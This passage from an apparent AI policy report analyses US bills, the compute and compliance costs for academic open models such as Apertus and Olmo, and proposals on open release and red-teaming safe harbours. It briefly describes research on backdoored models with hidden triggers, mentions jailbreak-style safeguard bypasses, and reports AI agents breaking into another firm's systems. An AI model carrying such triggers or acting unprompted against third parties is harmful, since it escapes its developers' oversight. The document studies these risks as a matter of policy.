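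The effect on universities would differ by state. The federal law would not include New York's exemption for its colleges, so Columbia would need a transparency report for a large enough model it published as research. Stanford, which has no exemption in California, would probably go from having a large developer's duties to having those of the lowest tier. Smaller labs would benefit most, because the limit on state laws covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. No state could make Larkfield report incidents involving its present model, and the federal government would not require it to.

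Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which leaves stronger state laws in place. A university would then have to follow both federal and state rules. They call the revised bill the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals because it sets no binding safety standards.

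### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published the outline on 19 November and the discussion draft on 2 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

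Critics object that developers would need federal permission to publish a model. They are largely right about the open models that the bill covers. The government can block a closed model after its launch, so a power to block is different from a requirement of approval. With open weights, the government can block a release effectively only before the upload. If evaluators must finish their tests first and the Secretary can then say no, the developer needs permission in practice. The objection would be wrong about open models in general, since the sponsors describe requirements for frontier AI.

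In their November statements, the sponsors address a broader worry about government power, but none mentions open weights or universities. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide use, and that the bill gives them clear rules. Jacobs's answer covers emergency orders, but routine testing against federal standards would affect open releases even without an emergency. Maloy's defence is better because a developer can test an open model before release just as it can test a closed one.

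The other objection is that developers would be responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The clearest case is a company that runs an unmodified copy of Larkfield's model as an agent, which then breaks into another firm's computers without anyone asking it to. Larkfield would be liable even though it didn't run the model and couldn't have stopped it. OpenAI's models caused an accident of this kind in July, when they broke into Hugging Face.

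Liability for harm caused by a fine-tuned copy is harder to assign. If a criminal trains the model to attack hospitals, it does what the criminal intended but not what Larkfield intended. The lab would escape liability if the test were whether the model departed from its user's intentions, but a test based on the developer's intentions could cover almost any misuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If a bank's version then misbehaves, the cause may be Larkfield's original training, the bank's changes or a combination of the two.

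The critics' claim is therefore plausible, but it holds only if the law treats a modified copy as still the original developer's model. SB 1047 settled this with compute and cost thresholds, and the European Commission uses a threshold of one third of the original model's compute. The sponsors said in November that they were still seeking comments, and adding a similar rule would be useful. Lawmakers could also limit an open developer's liability to faults that testing before release could have found. The developer would still have a reason to test, but a nonprofit would not have to insure against the actions of everyone who downloads its model.

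The draft covers more than individual releases. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, may grow. The centre could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Larkfield could follow such a rule in its own lab but could not ensure that a person supervised every downloaded copy. To prevent automated research everywhere, the centre would have to stop the publication of models capable of it.

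The draft's timing weakens it particularly for open models. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If open models stayed less than a year behind closed ones, developers could publish open models as capable as today's best closed systems long before the required testing began.

### Other late-2026 drafts

Hashim and colleagues describe only one current proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would assess it, as under the FRONTIER Act. Approval before release suits open weights better than an emergency order afterwards, because the release can still be prevented. The effect on academics would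 depend on who paid the verifier. A company could treat the assessment as a routine cost, but Larkfield might be unable to afford one even if its model were safe.

Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care could work much like the final version of SB 1047. For a developer of open-weight models, the main question in court would be whether it had taken reasonable care before publishing the weights, since it could do little afterwards.

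Anthropic's draft would limit the government's power more tightly. The company circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. The government could block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such risks within 72 hours, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results.

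A company spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that Anthropic had advocated since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The word "imminent" causes the most difficulty for open weights. When a developer is about to publish a model, the government may know that it could help someone make a weapon, but not whether anyone is about to try. If imminence requires a known plot, the government may be unable to act until the plotters already have the weights. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but it covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Under Anthropic's draft, the government apparently could not block an open model that gave expert help with nerve gas.

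## What universities and nonprofit labs would owe: Apertus and OLMo as test cases

The model from Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, more than Apertus or Olmo (earlier spelled OLMo), two of the best-known real models from universities and nonprofits. Apertus comes from two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre, and Olmo comes from Ai2, an American nonprofit. Both used too little computation to fall under the American laws and bills that start at 10^26 operations. But the European Union's lower tier covers models of their size, and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit training them.

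### Who paid, and what they published

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). CSCS granted the project computing time on Alps, its public supercomputer. The team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, all under permissive terms. For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, it trained the same model on 2 trillion more tokens and added images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

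Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens, counting two parallel runs in one stage. The researchers published the data, code, logs and intermediate versions, so outsiders can trace the model's reasoning back to its training text. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science, about half of it from Nvidia.

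### Where the models fall against the thresholds

The usual rule of thumb gives

Apertus: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Olmo 3: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10^24 for Apertus, 7% more than the rule of thumb gives, probably because the rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. The additional training for Apertus 1.5 raises the rule-of-thumb figure to about 7.1 × 10^24.

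| Threshold | Rules that use it | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The EU AI Act's lower tier | Above | Above |
| 10^24 | Registration under the Center for AI Policy's draft; the ban in MIRI's draft treaty | Just above | Above |
| 10^25 | The EU's upper tier; ControlAI's training licence | Below | Below |
| 10^26 | SB 1047; the California, New York and Illinois laws; the FRONTIER Act | Below | Below |

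Apertus 1.5 would need 14 times as much training compute to reach 10^26 operations, and Olmo 3 about 90 times as much. ControlAI's compute licence would affect such projects in the United States sooner, because a machine like Alps, with 10,752 Nvidia chips, has a peak speed about 100 times the licence's limit.

Compute is a poor guide to which of the two models is more capable. Ettinger and colleagues tested the first Apertus and a later version of their own model, Olmo 3.1 Think, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Olmo scored 78.1% and Apertus 0.1%, although Olmo's base model took about a sixth of the compute. Much of the difference comes from training Olmo to reason step by step, which Apertus could not do until version 1.5. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would still have covered Apertus but not Olmo.

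Apertus could still enter the EU's upper tier without any single large training run, because the European Commission adds any computation a provider later does on a model to that model's total. At 70 billion parameters, Apertus would reach 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion training tokens, and it has already been trained on 17 trillion. If each new version adds 2 trillion, the fourth would cross the threshold, or the third by the team's own way of counting. The Swiss universities plan regular updates, so they may have to choose between notifying the Commission and starting again with a new model.

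Ai2 is not moving towards the thresholds. *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) describes its newest suite, five models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. The largest would need more than 6 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^23 operations. K2-V2, an academic model from the open-model project LLM360, is the same size as Apertus. A model of that size would need 238 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

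### What a run of 10^26 operations would cost

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips are, how much of that speed the developer achieves, and the hourly price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × share achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour.

Olmo 3 occupied 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. Their figures imply that the main stage of training ran at about 30% of an H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, including time lost to crashes. The Apertus figures imply a similar share, so 30% is a realistic assumption for an academic team.

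| Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2 | $187 million |
| 50% | $2 | $112 million |
| 30% | $3 | $281 million |

Jack Clark's estimate of $70 million, which came up in the debate over SB 1047, is lower than all three. Training at that cost would require much cheaper or more efficiently used hardware. None of these figures includes staff, failed experiments or data, so the whole project would cost more.

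The run would cost $187 million, more than the $152 million that Ai2 is due to receive and almost five times Larkfield's annual budget. It would take a year on all of Alps, and more than ten years on Ai2's cluster of 1,024 chips. Jupiter, a European supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 chips of the kind in Alps, could finish in five and a half months if it did nothing else. Fei-Fei Li's warning that public investment might bring universities under a law like SB 1047 is therefore plausible, but a country would have to decide to spend the money on one model.

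Some proposals also set a threshold for a developer's total spending. According to CSIS, a pending Michigan bill covers developers that spend over $5 million on compute for one model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. The main Apertus run took about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million at the same price per chip-hour, so it would meet the first condition. Its developers would not meet the second unless they spent far more on other models.

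### What compliance involves

Most of the rules combine the same few tasks. Their costs behave differently as a model gets larger.

| Task | What determines the cost |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | The model's size and abilities, and the number of dangers to test for |
| Documentation | Mostly fixed, with smaller costs for each new version |
| Security for the weights | How attractive the model is to thieves, and how long it stays unpublished |
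| Outside audits | A minimum fee, then the size and complexity of the organisation |
| Incident reporting | Someone has to be available at all times, and more users mean more reports |
| Legal advice | Mostly fixed for each country or state |

Fixed compliance costs are the strongest reason to worry about small developers. Suppose documentation, legal advice and a contact for incidents cost $500,000 a year, whatever the size of the model. That would equal 18% of the computing bill for Olmo 3, 4% for Apertus, and less than 0.3% for the $187 million run.

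A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company without a quality management system for high-risk AI would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The study mainly priced the staff time that each duty would take. Developers of general-purpose models fall under a different part of the EU's rules and do not need this system, so the figures indicate only the likely scale of formal compliance work. They also predate the Code of Practice, which calls for far more safety testing.

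The cost of evaluations is harder to predict. A few automated tests cost little, but a serious attempt to make the model dangerous can resemble a second training project. Olmo 3's post-training, which taught the base model to follow instructions and reason, took about nine days and cost up to $440,000 in computing if it used the whole cluster. Spending the same amount to retrain the model for hacking or biology would add 16% to the Olmo 3 bill, not including specialists' pay. The same training on a model with ten times the parameters would take ten times the compute.

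Security need not be a large expense for either team. Both publish their weights, and stronger open models are already available, so a thief would gain little by stealing either model before release. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparisons, the Chinese open model Qwen 3 beats Apertus on all but one of the listed tests and beats Olmo 3.1 on several.

Incident reporting involves little paperwork but takes more staff than one might expect. The shortest deadline in the EU's Code is two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure. CSIS lists longer limits of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. These limits apply only in the upper tier, so the Apertus team does not have to file such reports. It has nevertheless set up a public system for reporting dangerous or faulty outputs, which also lets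 it learn what happens on other people's machines. A university that had to meet the two-day limit would need staff to read the reports year-round, including during the summer holidays.

### What the Apertus team did to meet EU rules

The Swiss universities released Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. They designed it to comply with the AI Act's data rules instead of relying on the exemption for scientific research. Because Apertus is open source and was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

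Before training, the Apertus team addressed copyright by checking which websites had blocked common AI crawlers as of January 2025 in robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. It removed those sites' pages even from older collections, going back to 2013. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. During training, it used the "Goldfish" method, which leaves some tokens out of the learning target to keep the model from memorising long passages word for word.

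Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the method by adding book passages to the training data up to 128 times. Apertus reproduced them no more closely than passages it had never seen. The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 test passages, which the model reproduced closely. These came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that appear on the web in slightly different copies. Most of these works are out of copyright, so the legal risk is small, but a modern text that many sites had copied could cause the same problem.

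The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5 in eight pages. It lists the main datasets and their terms, and names no representative in the EU, which fits the open-source exemption. It also shows that compliance takes continuing work. The newest training data dates from April 2026, but the team reused its opt-out list from January 2025. Content from a site that began refusing AI crawlers between those dates may therefore be in the training data, although the team says it respects machine-readable opt-outs in general.

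Many companies did worse. More than six months after the EU published its template, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), two researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found that none of the major providers with updated models had published a summary. Their group, the AI Accountability Lab (2026), gave the first Apertus summary 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness, the highest scores of any it had assessed. When enforcement began in August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported average grades of C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab wrote its own grading scheme, and a developer that publishes all its data can describe it more easily. Even so, the results suggest that universities can handle this kind of paperwork.

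Apertus was unusually large for a university project, however. Its technical report names about 100 people, including two advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. A group of five doctoral students would struggle to do what Apertus did. The report already included, for scientific reasons, much of the documentation that the exemption waives, such as the architecture, the compute and the estimated electricity use of 5 gigawatt-hours.

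The download terms for the latest release could put the exemption in question. Swiss AI's download page for the smaller version, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, requires users to accept a use policy and share their email address and username. The European Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the provider needs it strictly for security. If the team only wanted to notify users of updates, a strict regulator could object. Losing the exemption would be manageable because most of the missing documents already exist, but the team would need a representative in the EU.

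The team handles requests to delete personal data partly through updates. It changes its filters, releases new weights at least twice a year and advises users to replace their copies every six months, but it cannot force them to.

The Apertus team's safety work was lighter than a strict licence would require. The team ran standard tests and manually checked whether the finished models would help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. It found nothing that would have justified a delay. It did not try to make the models resist deliberate attempts to bypass their safeguards, since users could remove those safeguards anyway, and it left that protection to whoever builds a product with the models. This is sensible for a model well behind the frontier, but a panel applying the Center for AI Policy's criteria to a high-concern model would want to know how dangerous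 the model became once someone had retrained it.

### A $50,000 project on a frontier model

Most academic groups will never train a model like Apertus. They are more likely to download one and change it. Suppose a university group spends $50,000 on fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. At $2 an hour and 30% of peak speed, the money buys

25,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (2.97 × 10^14) ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 operations.

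That is enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 11 billion tokens, far more than anyone needs to remove its safeguards. The group then publishes the result.

| Rule or proposal | The group's position |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's draft | Appears to need its own permits if the model is of high concern |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties, because the project costs less than $10 million |
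| EU AI Act | Not a provider, because it uses far less than a third of the original compute |
| China's Interim Measures | No duties unless it offers a service to the public in mainland China |
| California's SB 53 | No duties if only its own compute counts; otherwise a frontier developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempt if it belongs to an accredited college in the state and this is academic research; otherwise as in California |
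| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, but the wording makes the broader reading easier |
| ControlAI's plan | Needs an application licence, with automatic approval if it adds no significant capability |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| US export rules | No licence needed, because it intends to publish |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear whether fine-tuning makes it a frontier developer; if so, probably in the lowest tier |
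| SAFE AI Act | Unclear who would be responsible for the modified copy |

For the same project, the group might owe nothing or need the consent of two governments. Under the state laws, what it owes could also depend on its employer. If the compute used to train the original model counts and the developer is a private university with revenue above $500 million, the $50,000 project would give the university the duties of a large AI company. Ten hours of legal advice on what the group owes, at $500 an hour, would use up a tenth of the budget.

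A clear minimum threshold for modifiers would solve this problem for universities and small firms. It would also exempt some risky projects, since $50,000 is enough to train a model for hacking. Lawmakers who accept that gap need to make the original developer test, before release, whether others could modify its model in this way, as SB 1047 would have done.

### Should universities be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that academics have little compute and that their work benefits the public. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search the records of the cantonal parliament. Researchers at EPFL have built an openly documented medical model partly on Apertus. A company could pass the fixed costs of a licence on to its customers. If those costs stopped a university from publishing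 a model like Apertus, all these users would lose out.

Limited compute is a weak argument for exempting universities. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, it already keeps them outside the rules. An exemption would matter only if a university trained a model as large as a leading company's, and then its compute would no longer be limited. Limited compute is a good reason to set the threshold high, or to object to one as low as MIRI's, but it doesn't justify treating two equally powerful models differently depending on who trained them.

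The case for equal duties starts with the fact that a published model can be misused whether a university or a company trained it. Academic models can also reach many people. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, despite weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. That figure may overstate the number of users, since automated systems can download the same file many times. But a dangerous model that spread as widely would be just as hard to recall if a university had published it as if a company had.

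Companies could also avoid the rules by having exempt universities train models for them. For example, a company could give a university $187 million of computing time, the university could train a model as research and publish it, and the company could sell access to it the next day, possibly without anyone having assessed its risks. To prevent this, a law could end the exemption if a company supplies most of the computing time or gets early access to the model.

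Such a rule would have to allow ordinary partnerships. The Apertus team thanks the telecoms company Swisscom and the model-hosting company Hugging Face for their support, and Nvidia is paying for about half of Ai2's new programme. A test that excluded every project with corporate help would exclude both Apertus and the Ai2 programme. A requirement to publish everything to everyone at once would stop a sponsor from paying for early access. The sponsor could still use the model afterwards, so someone would still need to assess the risks of a large enough model.

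Treating the duties separately can reconcile the arguments about cost and risk. A government could exempt academics from the registration fees, yearly audits and frequent reports, which are mostly fixed costs, and still require tests before they publish a model above the threshold. It could also pay for the tests or run them itself. A few million dollars for evaluation would be a modest addition for a university that has just used $187 million of public computing time, but a group that fine-tunes a model for $50,000 could not afford it. Public testing would therefore have to be free, or the threshold for the duty would have to be much higher.

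A clause like New York's, which exempts only accredited colleges in the state, would also not exempt Ai2, although *Olmo 3* has co-authors from the University of Washington, Stanford, Princeton, MIT and several other universities. Independent institutes and volunteer groups often have less money for lawyers than the exempt universities.

Accreditation appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to check. Exempting all nonprofits would be just as easy to check but too broad. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a wealthy foundation could finance a frontier model today. An exemption with a spending limit, a duty to publish results, and a ban on exclusive access for sponsors would cover Ai2 and a small university lab but not a nonprofit with a billion-dollar computing budget. Officials would have to examine budgets and contracts to apply it, and donated computing time would need a dollar value,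 as it did under SB 1047.

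## Proposals that require open release or researcher access

A university exempt from all licensing requirements would still depend on companies for most of the models it studies. Public computing, such as the CalCompute cluster in SB 1047, would give it computing power but not another developer's weights. A government could widen access by granting companies permission or legal protection only if they share more. It could also require companies to share outright, or protect outsiders who test their models.

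Full weights let researchers retrain a model, examine the computation behind its answers, and repeat one another's experiments on the same weights. OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that open weights had helped academic research on how models work internally. With weights alone, researchers cannot repeat the original training, because that requires the data and code. In *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls open weights progress but argues that science needs fully open-source models.

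### An antitrust bargain

The leading American AI companies want to cooperate against the theft and copying of their models, but say antitrust law deters them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts condemn price fixing outright but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Two companies that shared details of an attempted theft would probably win such a case, but they could not be sure in advance. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to remove that doubt for legitimate security work.

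In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that companies commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule in return for an antitrust safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Companies that declined could go on training and selling models as before, so the scheme is not a licence.

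The release schedule addresses a commercial problem. American companies publish weights voluntarily and irregularly, so businesses that want to run a model themselves cannot plan around the next release and often start with China's Qwen or DeepSeek. Those models are also cheap, because any firm with servers can host them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese models much more easily than those of American ones.

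Because the evaluation is independent, the developer would not judge its own model. Whoever set the pass mark would hold much of the power, and in July 2026 the United States still had no detailed safety standards for models (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). In 2024, NTIA had recommended that the government define which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights, and make the results public where possible.

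The release schedule can also conflict with the safety test. Suppose a company has to publish a version of its best model every January, and evaluators find that this year's version, with its safeguards removed, can break into hospital networks. The company should not publish it. But if failing the test cancels the obligation while the antitrust protection continues, a company that wants to keep its weights private has little reason to make a version that passes. Congress could prevent this by requiring the company to publish the strongest version that passes, even if smaller or older.

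The bargain works only if companies want the safe harbour enough to release their weights in exchange. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, many would cooperate under existing law and keep their weights closed. The companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown of AI development. The Trump administration dismissed this request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A broader exemption would be more valuable to the companies and so might lead to more open releases, but it would also do more damage to competition if they abused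 it. The proposal is easier to defend if the protection covers only security and safety work.

Dean Ball, whose draft transparency law favoured light rules, has objected that open weights discourage investment at the frontier, because customers who can run a nearly equal model at cost may stop paying for the best one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if customers switch, the better model was not worth its price to them, and that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will destroy the investment in it. Open releases could still reduce that investment without ending it. How much would depend on how long a company could sell a model before it had to publish a version, so the interval in the schedule matters as much to investors as to users.

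Exchanging weights for antitrust protection would give universities models they could retrain, inspect and share without applying to anyone, but not the training data or access to models that companies were still holding back. Hedlin suggests that the government could promote American open models more directly by making the development of safer ones a national priority.

### Small copies of large models

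*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) would let developers keep their frontier models private but require them to publish small "analog" models built the same way. An analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the frontier model, so a model with a trillion parameters would need an analog of 5 to 50 billion. The developer would use a closely matching design and the same training data, then train the analog further to imitate the frontier model. It would publish the analog's weights one to three months after releasing the frontier model, under terms that allow broad use, with the training scripts or equivalent documentation and a general description of the data. Regulators could fine a company that failed to comply or suspend its future releases.

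The case for the mandate depends on whether findings carry over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on two experiments with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen way, such as towards refusing harmful requests.

In the first experiment, Narmeen Oozeer (a co-author of the proposal) and others trained a model with half a billion parameters to misbehave whenever its input contained a hidden trigger. They found a vector that almost eliminated the bad behaviour. They then trained a small network to translate between the internal activity of different models, and used it to transfer the vector to models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters with the same hidden flaw. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the rate with vectors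 made for those models.

Andrew Lee and others found that models with 1 to 70 billion parameters arrange their tokens in very similar ways. They used that similarity to move vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models into an 8-billion-parameter model, where the vectors worked much like that model's own. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing.

These results are encouraging but cover a much smaller jump in size than the mandate would require. Neither team steered a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The first team moved a vector into a model six times the size of the original, and the second into one eight times the size. A size cap of 0.5% to 5% would mean a jump of 20 to 200 times, into models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The finding about 70-billion-parameter models concerns how they represent individual tokens, which is weaker evidence about complex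 behaviour.

Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only at the largest scale, and that research on whether findings transfer from a smaller analog to the large model is young. If a large model can plan a cyberattack and its analog cannot, researchers cannot find the internal mechanism for that skill by examining the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators introduce the mandate gradually, starting with a voluntary year. Regulators would keep checking whether findings transfer and use the mandate alongside other safety rules. This is a good case for a pilot, but it does not yet justify treating tests on an analog as evidence that the large model is safe.

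Outsiders would also need the developer's help to check a result. Translating a vector into the large model requires access to that model's internals, which the mandate leaves private. A university could discover a promising safeguard on the analog, but only the developer could test whether it works on the large model.

If the small analog model resembles the large one closely enough for safeguards to transfer, some attacks may transfer too, and attackers could practise on the analog unobserved. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before publication and let the developer use the full three months to fix any problems the evaluation finds. The evaluators would have to try attacks developed on the analog against the large model, since the analog may look harmless when tested alone.

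The compliance cost is low, though probably higher than the paper's $92,759 for an analog of 8 billion parameters. That figure allows 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training. On Nvidia H100s at 30% of peak speed, this is enough for about 130 billion tokens, whereas the Apertus team used 15 trillion. Training on that much text would take

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

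or about 670,000 chip-hours and $1.35 million at $2 an hour. For a company that has just spent $187 million on a run of 10^26 operations, this adds less than 1%. The same bill would be a burden for Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, and would achieve little, because Larkfield already publishes its full model. An exemption for developers that do so would cost the public nothing.

Researchers could freely inspect, retrain and repeat experiments on an analog, but they could not fully reproduce its training from a general description of the data. An analog may be enough for a group that studies how language models represent grammar. It would provide only indirect evidence for a group that wants to know whether a particular frontier model hides its intentions.

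### Openness graded by risk

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes basing how openly a developer may share a model on that model's assessed risk. The largest of the ten most downloaded open text models has about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a single rule for all open weights makes little sense. Under the proposal, developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that its risks could be controlled. Transformer's essay on the same approach, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggests that more advanced models would face stricter conditions and that some weights might eventually go only to verified users.

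AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) would permit powerful open models by default, unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It treats developers as only one safeguard among several, since banks can block payments and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen customers. Like Jeremy Howard, AI Frontiers objects to leaving the strongest models with a few companies.

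The two positions agree on more than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers accepts that closed models are easier to monitor and withdraw. If necessary, it would require outside evaluation before release, a report to a government institute and a written justification of the decision. The two positions disagree about what should happen when the evaluation is inconclusive.

| What evaluators find | *Beyond the Binary* | AI Frontiers |
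|---|---|---|
| Good evidence that the risk is low | Publish | Publish |
| Signs of danger, but no clear estimate of the harm | Restrict until the developer shows it can manage the risk | Publish, with a documented decision |
| Confident evidence of severe risk that nothing else can reduce | Restrict | Restrict |

Most new abilities will fall in the middle row at first. Precaution has an advantage there because a government can relax a restriction later, but nobody can recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* also warns that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. The objection to precaution is that regulators may never consider the evidence of safety sufficient, so a temporary restriction could become permanent and people would lose unmeasured benefits. One answer is to give each restriction an expiry date and require the regulator to justify renewing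 it.

The type of danger also matters. In August 2025 AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Anthropic's Mythos has since made that claim outdated for hacking. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes a stronger argument about biological and chemical weapons, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that text cannot supply. Hacking requires none of these, so a graded scheme could reasonably set a lower threshold for restricting models that are good at cyberattacks than for models that are good at chemistry. However, the argument about defenders in the July industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) favours giving security teams early access to models that are good at cyberattacks.

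Some developers already stage their releases voluntarily. Thinking Machines, the American AI company that published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, tests its models, releases them gradually and supports defenders before publishing them more widely. It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they can, a developer could publish a strong model without its most dangerous skills, and the conflict between the two positions would matter much less. *Beyond the Binary* stresses that under voluntary schemes, one company can publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous.

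Academics lose more than it may appear when weights go only to verified users instead of the public. A verified team could retrain and inspect the model as thoroughly as if the weights were public, but it could not post its modified version, so only other verified teams could check the work. A doctoral student abroad, or a volunteer group without an institution, might never qualify. Restricted access is much better for research than none, but it is a poor substitute for public release where that is safe.

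### Protection for people who test closed models

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors proposed a smaller change in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies' terms of service often forbid what safety tests involve, such as trying to make a model produce instructions for a weapon. Researchers who do this risk a lawsuit or, more often, a suspended account, so some avoid the work or don't disclose their findings.

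Longpre and his co-authors asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows company rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to close researchers' accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). To keep impostors out, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Both promises are necessary because legal protection does little for researchers who have lost access to the model.

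OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. The European Union's Code of Practice went further in 2025. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk after release. They also agree to refrain from legal or technical retaliation against those evaluators for testing these models and publishing the results within certain rules. The companies choose the evaluators by criteria they publish.

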